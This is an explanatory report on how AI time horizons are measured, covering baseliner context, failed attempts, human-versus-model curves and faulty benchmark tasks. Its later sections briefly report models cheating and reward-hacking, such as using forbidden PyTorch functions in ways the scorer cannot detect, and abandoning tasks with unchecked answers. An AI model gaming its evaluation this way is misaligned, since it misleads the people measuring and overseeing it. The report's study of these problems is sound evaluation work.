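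## What familiarity with a codebase is worth

Timing more baseliners makes the estimate of a task's length more precise, but it cannot correct for knowledge that they all lack. A contractor new to a project must find out where things are and why they are built that way, which the project's own staff already know. METR calls such knowledge *context*, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use to complete a task but that the task description omits and most outside experts don't know.

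A maintainer looks after a software package and decides which changes go into it. When fixing a bug, for example, a maintainer may guess the cause from past bugs in the same package and find the faulty code quickly because it is familiar. They also know whether their organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough repair.

The definition separates context from skill by who else has the knowledge. Suppose a maintainer sees a crash and remembers that the same part of the program failed in the same way last year. An outside expert could not know that, so the maintainer is using context. If the crash instead comes from a well-known quirk of a popular library, most experts in the field would recognise it too, so recognising it is skill, even if the maintainer first met the quirk in last year's bug. A strong engineer on their first day in a new repository (a project's store of code and its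 history) has skill but no context.

Outsiders can learn some context by reading the code, and their baseline includes the time this takes. But if nobody wrote down that an odd-looking line must stay because an older program depends on it, they have to ask or guess.

### Insiders and outsiders on the same issues

METR compared maintainers with outside contractors on five recent issues (written requests to fix or change something) from one of its own repositories. METR's staff needed these issues resolved anyway. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so the researchers split it, making six tasks. They recorded how long the maintainers took, had the contractors try some of the same tasks, and ran three AI models from 2024 on all six.

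Maintainers scored each solution by hand, reviewing it as they would any pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). A solution scored 1 if they could merge it (accept it into the project) as it was, and 0.75 if they had quibbles but could still merge it. It scored 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework. METR also tried using contractors as scorers, but their scores correlated at only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers. Contractors took 8 minutes per review and maintainers took 3.5, so context helps with judging code as well as writing it, though by a smaller factor.

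| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: a step in a data pipeline crashes while saving a plot | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 |
| Issue 8: a statistical procedure fails to reweight its data | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| Issue 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 1 | 14 |
| Issue 11: add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 |
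| Issue 9, first job | 235 min | no attempt | – | – |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | no attempt | – | – |

This is the 5- to 18-fold gap that Witkin cites against METR's baselines. The low end is the ratio of 5.7 on Issue 8, where the contractor's solution still needed changes before it could be merged. Finishing it would have taken longer, so 5.7 is a minimum. On the three tasks where the contractor's solution could be merged, the ratio was between 14 and 19.

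Issue 8 also shows why outsiders were slow. Apart from its title, the request was one sentence about how the hierarchical bootstrapping did not reweight runs. (Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times.) A contractor had to work out which code this meant and what the weights should be, which someone who had worked on that analysis would already know.

Four pairs of times from one repository are very little data, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Individual times vary by roughly a factor of 2 in METR's data. If they vary that much here, one person would rarely take five times as long as another on the same task, yet the outsider took at least five times as long on all four.

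However, some of the gap comes from missing skills rather than missing context. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors asked what DVC was (a tool for tracking data and rerunning pipelines) and needed reminding what bootstrapping meant. Plenty of outside experts know both, so by METR's own definition these contractors lacked some relevant skills. Contractors who already knew the tools would probably have been faster, but the experiment can't show by how much.

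### An entry cost or a multiplier

The gap may be better described as a fixed delay than as a ratio. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. These differences fit a fixed delay of about 80 minutes for finding one's way into an unfamiliar repository at least as well as they fit a multiplier.

The two descriptions predict very different times for longer work. The first job in Issue 9 took a maintainer 235 minutes. If lacking context multiplies the time by 12, the geometric mean of the four ratios, a contractor would need 47 hours. If it adds a fixed 80 minutes, the contractor would need five and a quarter hours. No contractor attempted this job, the only one that could have distinguished between the two descriptions.

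The truth probably lies between them. A larger job usually requires learning more of the code, but the contractor learns while working and has some familiarity with the project by the third day. A small check on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, suggests that the ratio shrinks as tasks get longer. Contractors took far longer than the time labels on most of the shortest issues, but not on the longer ones.

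Even on tasks that METR designed to need little context, baseliners spend time on overhead. On short tasks, reading the instructions and submitting took 25–75% of their time. Kwa and colleagues note that part of this overhead is fixed and doesn't depend on the task's difficulty.

The overhead also makes short tasks hard to rank. Of two tasks recorded at ten minutes, one might contain two and a half minutes of actual work and the other seven and a half. Such differences blur the relation between recorded time and difficulty, and may contribute to the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. An identical overhead on every task would instead make the relation steeper. With four minutes of reading on each, tasks recorded at five and ten minutes would contain one and six minutes of work, so AI difficulty should rise steeply between them.

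### Contractor times predicted the models' scores better

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the newer of two versions) and o1 attempted the six tasks at least five times each. Kwa and colleagues found that maintainer times predicted the results poorly, while contractor times were reasonably consistent with them. The table uses the time-horizon formula to check this roughly for the four tasks that have both maintainer and contractor times. It assumes that each model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical.

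| Model | 50% horizon on METR's suite | Expected success, using maintainer times | Expected success, using contractor times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 56% | 13% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 min | 76% | 28% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 39 min | 80% | 33% | 0.43 |

The actual scores include partial credit, so they are not quite success rates, but the predictions from the contractor times are clearly closer to them for all three models. If these had been 5- and 20-minute tasks by the standards of METR's suite, o1 should have solved most of them.

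The match is good only on average. The four tasks differed greatly in difficulty for o1, although the contractor times, all between 69 and 113 minutes, imply that they are about equally hard. The model averaged 0.875 on Issue 1 and 0.85 on the second job in Issue 9, but scored zero in every attempt at the other two. Issue 11, which only asked for simple comments in ten files, was the simplest task for maintainers, yet the three models failed it in about 30 attempts between them.

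Contractors and models also failed for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques the repository used, while the models consistently knew them but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. The issues were similarly difficult for both groups, but this may not last. A newer model that can take in a whole repository quickly might find such issues much easier than contractor times suggest, or it might keep failing where the information it needs isn't in the repository.

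A model can pass a project's tests without understanding its unwritten standards. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified issues. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they accepted only 68% of human solutions the projects had merged. Some of the rejected code broke other things or didn't fix the problem, and some ignored the project's conventions. Counting only mergeable solutions cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these issues from about 50 minutes to about 8. METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on the models' abilities, because they had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human newcomer would normally get comments and revise.

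### A horizon as the work of a new hire

These results support METR's comparison of its baseliners to new hires and freelance contractors. Whether context saves a proportion of the time or a fixed amount strongly affects how much of an established employee's work an agent with a given horizon can do. The table applies both rules from the internal experiment to longer tasks, purely as an illustration.

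| Contractor's time | Maintainer's time if context saves a factor of 12 | Maintainer's time if context saves 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 8 hours | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 40 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 38 hours 40 minutes |

The two rules differ by a factor of four at two hours and by almost twelve at a working week. When the best horizons were an hour or two, either rule implied that a maintainer could do an agent's tasks in well under an hour. For models that can do a week's work, the existing data don't settle whether a maintainer would need an afternoon or most of the week for the same work.

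Neither rule applies directly to METR's own suite. METR wrote those tasks to be self-contained, so an insider would have much less of an advantage than on a one-line request about METR's statistics code. METR still accepts that its task lengths are probably too long because the baseliners lack context. The agents lack that context too, so the comparison between agent and baseliner is fair, even though neither resembles an established employee.

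Skill has the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues believe their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the measured lengths shorter. METR is right to list skill and context as separate limitations in its January note, because an evaluator would have to correct them differently. Better contractors would finish faster, but they would still lack context unless they could spend, say, a week in the repository before the clock started.

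An AI that could handle month-long tasks might learn a project as a new employee does, and then do high-context work too. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, as the milestone for their forecasts partly because new employees begin to finish onboarding and produce value around then.

### Developers in their own repositories

The largest study of people who knew their codebases well tested whether AI tools save time, rather than what familiarity is worth. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their repositories for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real issues that took about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each issue whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the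 code editor Cursor. Issues took 19% longer with AI allowed. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

Several of the developers' comments fit the idea that models lack context. One developer said that AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places. Another pointed out that a model had no information showing that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. AI was more useful when the developers were doing unfamiliar work. One who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain steps in managing code changes, estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

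The numbers support the same conclusion, but less clearly. AI slowed developers more on issues where they rated themselves highly experienced, and on issues where they needed little outside documentation. Those ratings are about the type of task, though, so they at least partly measure skill. Every developer knew their repository well, so the trial had no low-context group for comparison. The repositories were also about ten years old and had over a million lines of code on average, and size alone could have made the models less useful. Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. The trial also timed people working with AI, not AI working alone, so its results can't be converted into a time horizon for high-context work.

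The slowdown had probably disappeared within a year. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). The new developers appear to have gained less, although the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise. Their repositories included smaller and younger projects, so they should have gained more if familiarity with a large, mature codebase were the main obstacle to AI's usefulness.

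METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest recent models speed developers up materially. This is plausible, but it rests more on what the developers said and the likely direction of the bias than on the measured times, since both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

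One developer admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. If that estimate is right, knowing the code was no longer much of an advantage on those issues. But the developers in the first trial had also been sure that AI was saving them time.

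## Failed, abandoned and unfinished attempts

A contractor spent 113 minutes on Issue 8 without finishing it, so completing the work would have taken longer. In METR's own task suite, the attempt would not have affected the task's length, because METR averages only successful attempts. How much leaving out failures shortens the task lengths depends on why people failed.

### What each kind of failure reveals

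A baseliner who submits a wrong answer needed more time than they took, but the extra time could be almost any amount. In HCAST tasks, baseliners can recover from most single mistakes, but not from submitting too early. At work, the same person might run the program, see an error and fix it in five minutes. Someone who misread the instructions could be hours from a correct answer, and a guess after ten minutes provides very little information about the task.

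When someone gives up, the time they spent is also a minimum for how long they would need to finish, and their reason for quitting matters even more. If they quit because they could see six more hours of work ahead, the task is long. If they were bored, we learn only that they hadn't finished yet. If they lacked the skills, they might never have finished, so their hours don't show how long a competent person would take.

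Running out of time is the easiest failure to interpret, because the time limit ends the attempt regardless of how the baseliner judges their progress. METR paid for up to eight hours per task, so a baseliner still working at that point needed more than eight hours.

An evaluator should leave out invalid attempts. If a scoring program rejects correct answers, a baseliner will fail however long they work. If a baseliner secretly uses a forbidden AI tool, they may succeed in less time than the task normally takes. The evaluator has to apply the same checks to successes and failures, because looking for faults only after someone fails would raise the measured human success rate.

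Kwa and colleagues at METR dropped every single-step SWAA task that more than one baseliner had failed, which cut the set from 71 to 66. This filter partly explains the very high human success rate on the remaining tasks.

### Why METR averages only the successes

The 2025 paper gives two different totals for attempts at the longer tasks. The main text reports 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. An appendix on HCAST alone reports the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts (62%).

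The paper doesn't explain the difference. The almost 100 extra attempts may be RE-Bench runs, which had no target score and so could not succeed in the HCAST sense. In that case, 62% would be the right figure for HCAST, and "about half failed" would overstate the failure rate. Void attempts may also be counted differently in the two totals. Either way, METR's averages leave out between 174 and 272 attempts.

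Kwa and colleagues did this because using the failures properly would have required knowing how the chance of success on each task rises with the time allowed, and that would have taken many more baselines.

Kwa and colleagues also wanted to exclude failures whose causes don't apply to AI models. Many baseliners seemed to lack the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because something interrupted them. Reviewers saw some people abandon tasks that looked within their abilities. Kwa and colleagues admit that their payment scheme contributed by giving baseliners an incentive to guess or leave early.

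However, models also give up. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause and found that the agent had abandoned the task prematurely, submitting a nonsensical or unchecked answer, in 8 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and 16 of 32 by o1. Such runs count against the model, while similar human attempts drop out of the data. This difference is reasonable if the human attempts serve only to measure the task, but it is a problem when someone compares human and model success rates directly.

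Even if every failure were an honest one, leaving them out would make long tasks look shorter. Suppose all baseliners are competent and persistent, and the eight-hour limit is the only reason anyone fails. If times are log-normal and one standard deviation is a factor of 2, METR's rule would on average give these results:

| True median time | Share who finish within 8 hours | Recorded task length |
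|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 98% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 84% | 3.3 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.6 hours |
| 16 hours | 16% | 5.6 hours |

The longest task actually takes eight times as long as the shortest, but its recorded length is only three times as long. A model that advanced from two-hour tasks to 16-hour ones would appear to have improved much less than it had. This is why Kwa and colleagues think they may have underestimated the pace of progress, and why they trust the lengths of longer tasks less. The effect is probably strongest for tasks of a few hours, because METR estimated the lengths of most tasks of eight hours or more instead of timing them.

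### Treating an exit as an unfinished attempt

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for data in which some waiting times are incomplete, or *censored*, as when a medical trial ends while many patients are still alive. In its January note, METR says that one could similarly treat a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours, and that this would increase its estimates of task length.

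Suppose five people try a task. Two succeed, after 2 and 4 hours, and three leave without an answer after 1, 6 and 8 hours. METR's rule takes the geometric mean of the successful times only, so the task length is √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 hours.

The simplest way to include the exits is to assume that everyone finishes at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of still being at work after *t* hours is then *e*^(−λ*t*). Each exit contributes that probability to the likelihood, and each success contributes λ*e*^(−λ*t*). The five people worked 21 hours in total, so multiplying the five terms gives

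$$L(\lambda) = \lambda^2 e^{-21\lambda}$$

This is largest at λ = 2/21. The estimated mean time is the inverse, 21/2 = 10.5 hours, which is the total time worked divided by the number of successes.

The estimate rises from 2.8 to 10.5 hours partly because the two figures are different kinds of average. METR's geometric mean is meant to estimate the median person's time, whereas 10.5 hours is the mean of a constant-rate model whose median is 7.3 hours. The fairest comparison is between means from the same model. Its mean is 3 hours without the exits and 10.5 hours with them, so counting the exits makes the estimate 3.5 times as long.

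A constant rate is also a poor description of programming. It implies that someone who has just started a four-hour job is as likely to finish in the next ten minutes as someone who has worked on it all afternoon. Log-normal times are more realistic. The table shows the estimated median under both models, again assuming that one standard deviation of log-normal times is a factor of 2.

| Exits included | Median, constant rate | Median, log-normal |
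|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Only the 8-hour exit | 4.9 hours | 4.6 hours |
| All three | 7.3 hours | 5.7 hours |

The 8-hour exit changes the estimate substantially in both models. The one-hour exit barely affects the log-normal estimate, because hardly anyone would have finished within an hour.

Both models assume that people who leave would have needed as much further time, on average, as people who had worked equally long and stayed. This assumption fails when people leave because they are discouraged. If the person who left after six hours had just discovered that their whole approach was wrong, they would probably have needed more time to finish than someone who was still making progress. Both models would then underestimate how long the task takes.

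Including unqualified people causes the opposite error, an overestimate of the task's length. If the task required programming a graphics processor and the people who left after one and six hours had never done so, they might never have finished. Survival analysis would still add their hours to the time a competent person needs. The analysis should exclude them, which lowers the estimate to the one in the middle row of the table.

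METR's failures include both kinds of people, so it is wrong either to leave out every failure or to treat every failure as unfinished. An evaluator could do better by asking people why they stopped and how much work they thought remained. The effect is smaller in METR's actual data than in this example, where three of five people fail. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

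### Did models pass a human horizon of 1.5 hours?

Kwa and colleagues also tried treating the baseliners as a model, fitting the usual curve to their successes and failures. The fit gave a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although one would expect around eight hours for people who have eight hours per task.

Kwa and colleagues rejected a direct comparison between the human and AI horizons because they thought the payment scheme had made the human horizon artificially short. Taken literally, the comparison would mean that AI overtook skilled professionals in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. In March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, eight times the human figure.

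The eight-hour limit supports their view. If people failed only by running out of time, almost everyone would finish a two-hour task, as the table of recorded lengths shows. But the fitted human curve gives a success rate of a little under 50% at that length. Most failures on such tasks must therefore come from wrong answers and early exits, which are the failures that pay and poor matching of people to tasks would affect.

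Matching also makes the human curve hard to interpret. The curve combines the results of many people, some of whom worked outside their speciality, whereas a single model has the same broad knowledge for every task. An employer would give a cryptography problem to a cryptographer, who could also ask a colleague for help. A pool of contractors can have a short horizon even if every task is easy for someone in the pool.

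Still, some of the human failures were surely real. Kwa and colleagues mention tasks that require guessing, which would be a problem for models too. Assuming that people always succeed would be as wrong as taking the 1.5 hours at face value.

A fairer test compares the models' time horizons with eight hours, the horizon one would expect of well-matched, motivated people given eight hours to work. The models of 2025 had not reached that. Opus 4.6 probably had, although its confidence interval is wide, and the models that can now finish a working week's task are clearly past it. But this test doesn't cover work that is less tidy than METR's tasks, and it compares the models with people who have to stop after one day. People given a month should have a much longer horizon, which nobody has measured.

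### Comparing the human and model curves directly

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate equals the human rate. People also fail more often on longer tasks, with a fitted success rate of only 22% at 16 hours, so the author sees no reason to require a 50% success rate from AI at every length.

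Let *h* and β be the 50% horizon and slope from METR's formula, with subscript *m* for the model and *p* for people. Setting the two success rates equal gives the task length *t** at which the curves cross:

$$\log t^* = \frac{\beta_m \log h_m - \beta_p \log h_p}{\beta_m - \beta_p}$$

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, and the author's figure for people is 98 minutes. People's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so they match GPT-5 at about 4.5 hours and do better on longer tasks. Measured by the task length at which people match them, models' horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If growth stayed exponential, the best model would match METR's baseliners on month-long tasks in December 2026, but the 50% horizon would not reach a month until November 2030.

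The measure grows so fast because its denominator shrinks towards zero as a model's slope approaches the human slope, which pushes the crossing point towards infinity. With length in base-2 logarithms, the human slope is 0.38. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a slope of 0.58 and crosses the human curve at 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slope of 0.40 and crosses it at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

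The author warns against taking that number literally, because small changes in slope can alter it enormously. If Opus 4.5 kept its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but had a slope of 0.41, the curves would cross at roughly 250 million minutes. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's slope, they would cross at about 38 hours. METR's data don't determine individual slopes nearly this precisely.

A model can also get a shallow slope by failing easy tasks. One commenter suspected that this explained Opus 4.5's result, and a test METR ran on Opus 4.6 shows how this happens. METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, it made the fitted curve steeper and cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The crossing measure is even more sensitive to slope, so a model could seem to surpass people on very long tasks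 because it had failed short ones.

The human curve matters just as much. To represent better-motivated people, the author left the human success rate unchanged on one-minute tasks but raised it from 22% to 50% on 16-hour tasks. This change cuts Opus 4.5's horizon to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4. Nobody knows whether 50% is right, but METR's account of its incentives makes that figure at least as plausible as 22%.

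The author's forecast of when AI catches up, which moves much less, uses a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. On that date, models would match people at every task length:

| Assumed human success at 16 hours | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| 22%, from METR's data | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 16 April 2027 |

The dates are close together largely because the author assumed a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, unlike an exponential curve. The hyperbola fit the crossing measure much better, but only after the author excluded GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author cautions that the result depends heavily on which models are included.

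The same commenter doubted that slopes were converging at all. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which depends only on the slope, was 5.5 for GPT-4 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with no steady trend between them. The author replied with a regression on METR's figures, which showed a statistically significant trend among OpenAI's later models (p ≈ 0.04). Across all companies, the trend was significant only when the regression included Opus 4.5, the model whose slope was in dispute.

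The commenter also asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% chance at a year-long task. The author answered that it depends on why the task is long. People can reliably finish a year of routine steps, but they may spend a year on a hard theorem without proving it. METR's human curve comes almost entirely from tasks of less than a day, so it can't show which of these kinds of year-long task the extrapolation describes.

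The author claims only that Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's existing baselines, not that it was better than properly motivated engineers. That claim is reasonable for tasks of the lengths METR tested. However, the 1.9-month doubling time is much weaker evidence about the pace of progress than METR's own trend.

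## Human attempts as a check that a task can be solved and is clearly stated

Human attempts help test the task itself, as well as measure how long it takes. A baseliner may fail because they were bored, badly matched to the task or short of time, but they may also fail because the task was broken and nobody could have succeeded. An evaluator who doesn't notice that a task is broken will blame the AI for the task's fault.

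A task is *solvable as given* if someone with the supplied files, tools and time could produce work that the scoring program accepts. It is *well specified* if a competent person can tell from the instructions and files what that work has to do. A task can have either property without the other. For example, a task with clear instructions is well specified but not solvable as given if a required package no longer installs.

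OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task with the opposite fault. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. To pass the hidden tests, a solution had to warn that the setting would be removed, using the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the AI model could not see. The task was solvable in a strict sense, since the right wording would pass, but nobody could have worked out that wording from the bug report.

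These faults look different from each other when a person attempts the task. In a broken environment, even an answer known to be correct fails. When the instructions leave something out, the person builds something sensible and the scoring program rejects it. The score is zero in both cases, so someone has to look at the work to find out why. A human attempt can also show that the scoring is too lenient, if a half-finished solution passes.

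### METR's rule of one human success

For the 2025 time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues confirmed that at least one person had completed each task. Many of these successes came from METR's own staff or from attempts made under other conditions and don't count as baselines, so a task can have a human success without a successful baseline. METR also used the lengths of some QA runs (attempts made to check that a task works) to estimate how long such tasks take.

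If a colleague of the task's author completes the task, that is good evidence that it can be solved, but weaker evidence that it is clearly stated. A METR employee, for example, may know what kind of answer the suite usually expects, or may have heard the author talk about the task. A competent outsider who has only the instructions is the best person to test them.

METR was stricter with the SWAA tasks and dropped the five that more than one person had failed. Each task had three or four attempts, and people failed about 5% of attempts across SWAA. If those failures were random, about one task at most would have had two or more. Most of the five were therefore probably confusing or unusually hard, though the failures alone can't show which.

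### Screening SWE-bench by reading it

A person had already solved every task in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each task is a resolved issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the pull request that resolved it supplies the hidden tests. Some of these tests fail before the fix and pass after it, while others check that the fix broke nothing else. But because the solution and the tests came from the same pull request, the solution passing the tests doesn't show whether someone else could pass them using only the issue and the code.

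OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The developers first had to pass a qualifying test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue left out too much and, separately, on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or more, or reported another serious problem.

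At least one developer objected to the issue description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of tasks overall and acknowledged that its rule for discarding tasks probably removed some sound ones. About 540 remained, and OpenAI chose 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could.

GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. A larger share of easy tasks could explain part of that rise. However, the average score of the agents OpenAI tested also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

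The developers read the tasks without solving them. OpenAI expected that a typical engineer would not solve all of the tasks that remained.

### What the readers missed

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults.

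In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The hidden tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't mentioned in the issue. If a working solution used another name, the tests crashed before checking anything.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the issue hadn't requested. A task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, came from a pull request that fixed three problems in one function. The issue described only one of them, so models often fixed it correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

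Three careful readers could easily miss the pylint fault, because the name appears in an import line rather than in a check of what the program does. Anyone who wrote a solution and ran the tests would probably have found it immediately. This is a good reason to have a person attempt the task, even when several people have already read it.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where one would expect more faults. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover tasks that o3 passed reliably, some of which may have had tests that were too lenient. If all 82 tasks were impossible, the maximum score would be about 84%, only slightly above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

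But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the supposedly impossible tasks. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks, so all three models had seen this material in training.

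The two faults made each other worse. A model that has memorised the original fix can supply the detail missing from the task description, while an equally good engineer who has not seen the fix fails. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The people who read the tasks in 2024 could not have prevented the memorisation, but better-specified tasks would have reduced its advantage.

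SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

| Review | Tasks reviewed | Engineers per task | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1,699 chosen at random | 3 | 68.3% of those reviewed |
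| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | at least 6 | 59.4% of those reviewed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 flagged by software | 5 | 34.1% of all 731 |

The engineers judged 249 SWE-Bench Pro tasks "broken", but some of these can still be passed. The other 482 tasks were sound, and the best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In the others, the model must have guessed or remembered the missing detail, or the engineers were too strict.

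### Tasks that METR removed or rewrote

METR found faults in its own suite too, despite its rule of one human success. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40. It also added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks. METR hasn't named the tasks it removed. It says it generally removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or they were easy to reward-hack, meaning that an agent could get the score without doing the job.

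METR doesn't explain how it found each fault, but its evaluation process would reveal many of them. According to METR's results page, tasks sometimes need fixing during an evaluation. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff checks to find runs that may involve cheating, and several people review those runs before the scores are final.

The 55 removed or redefined tasks make up almost a third of the original suite. Some of the changes may have been small, but a person had completed every one of these tasks, so the rule evidently missed many flawed tasks. It was unlikely to catch tasks that were easy to cheat on, since an honest person can complete such a task without noticing the loophole.

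Impossible tasks shorten time horizons, especially at high success rates. Suppose one task in ten is impossible at every length for the hypothetical agent from the first section, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. To pass half of all tasks, the agent now has to pass 56% of the solvable ones, so its 50% horizon falls to about 3 hours. To pass 80% of all tasks, it has to pass 89% of the solvable ones, so its 80% horizon falls to about 17 minutes. It can't reach 95% at any length. This is one reason METR does not publish a 99% horizon.

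### How much a success or a failure proves

One success without cheating shows that a task can be solved, at least in the environment where it happened. Software changes, and a task that works on one evaluator's machines may fail on another's. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that it validated on its own infrastructure.

A failure proves much less, because people also give up or run out of time on sound tasks. Suppose one task in ten is impossible, and everyone who tries a particular task fails. The table gives the probability that this task is impossible, for different success rates on sound tasks of the same kind.

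| Failures in a row | If people solve 60% of sound tasks | If people solve 20% of sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 12% |
| 3 | 63% | 18% |
| 5 | 92% | 25% |

Failures by five people are strong evidence of a fault in a task of ordinary difficulty, but very weak evidence of one in a very hard task. An evaluator who drops every very hard task that five people failed will mostly discard sound ones. Requiring at least one human success also discards sound tasks, because it excludes anything the available people can't do. Checking whether one failed solution meets the written instructions is usually more informative.

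A success can also mislead if it exploits a flaw in the task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. One RE-Bench task forbids certain functions from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but Kwa and colleagues note that models sometimes use them indirectly, in ways the scoring program can't detect. They found that this had no meaningful effect on their results.

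A solution can pass the tests without cheating and still not be good enough to merge, as with the SWE-bench Verified solutions that maintainers would have rejected. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of real issues. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found none that maintainers could merge without changes. It estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one.

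### When nobody available can attempt the task

A person can check a one-hour task in an afternoon, but a full human attempt at each of the much longer tasks in METR's newest suite would be slow and very expensive.

A model's success can replace a human's as evidence that a task is solvable, if reviewers confirm that the model completed the task honestly. To measure a time horizon, an evaluator also needs some tasks that no model has completed, but these are the tasks most likely to be broken. Keeping them all understates the models' ability, and dropping them all overstates it.

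Faulty tasks become a bigger problem as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining failures. If one task in ten is impossible and a model solves half of the rest, the impossible tasks account for 18% of its failures. If it solves 90% of the rest, they account for 53%. This is probably why SWE-bench Verified was useful for more than a year despite faults that later made it misleading.

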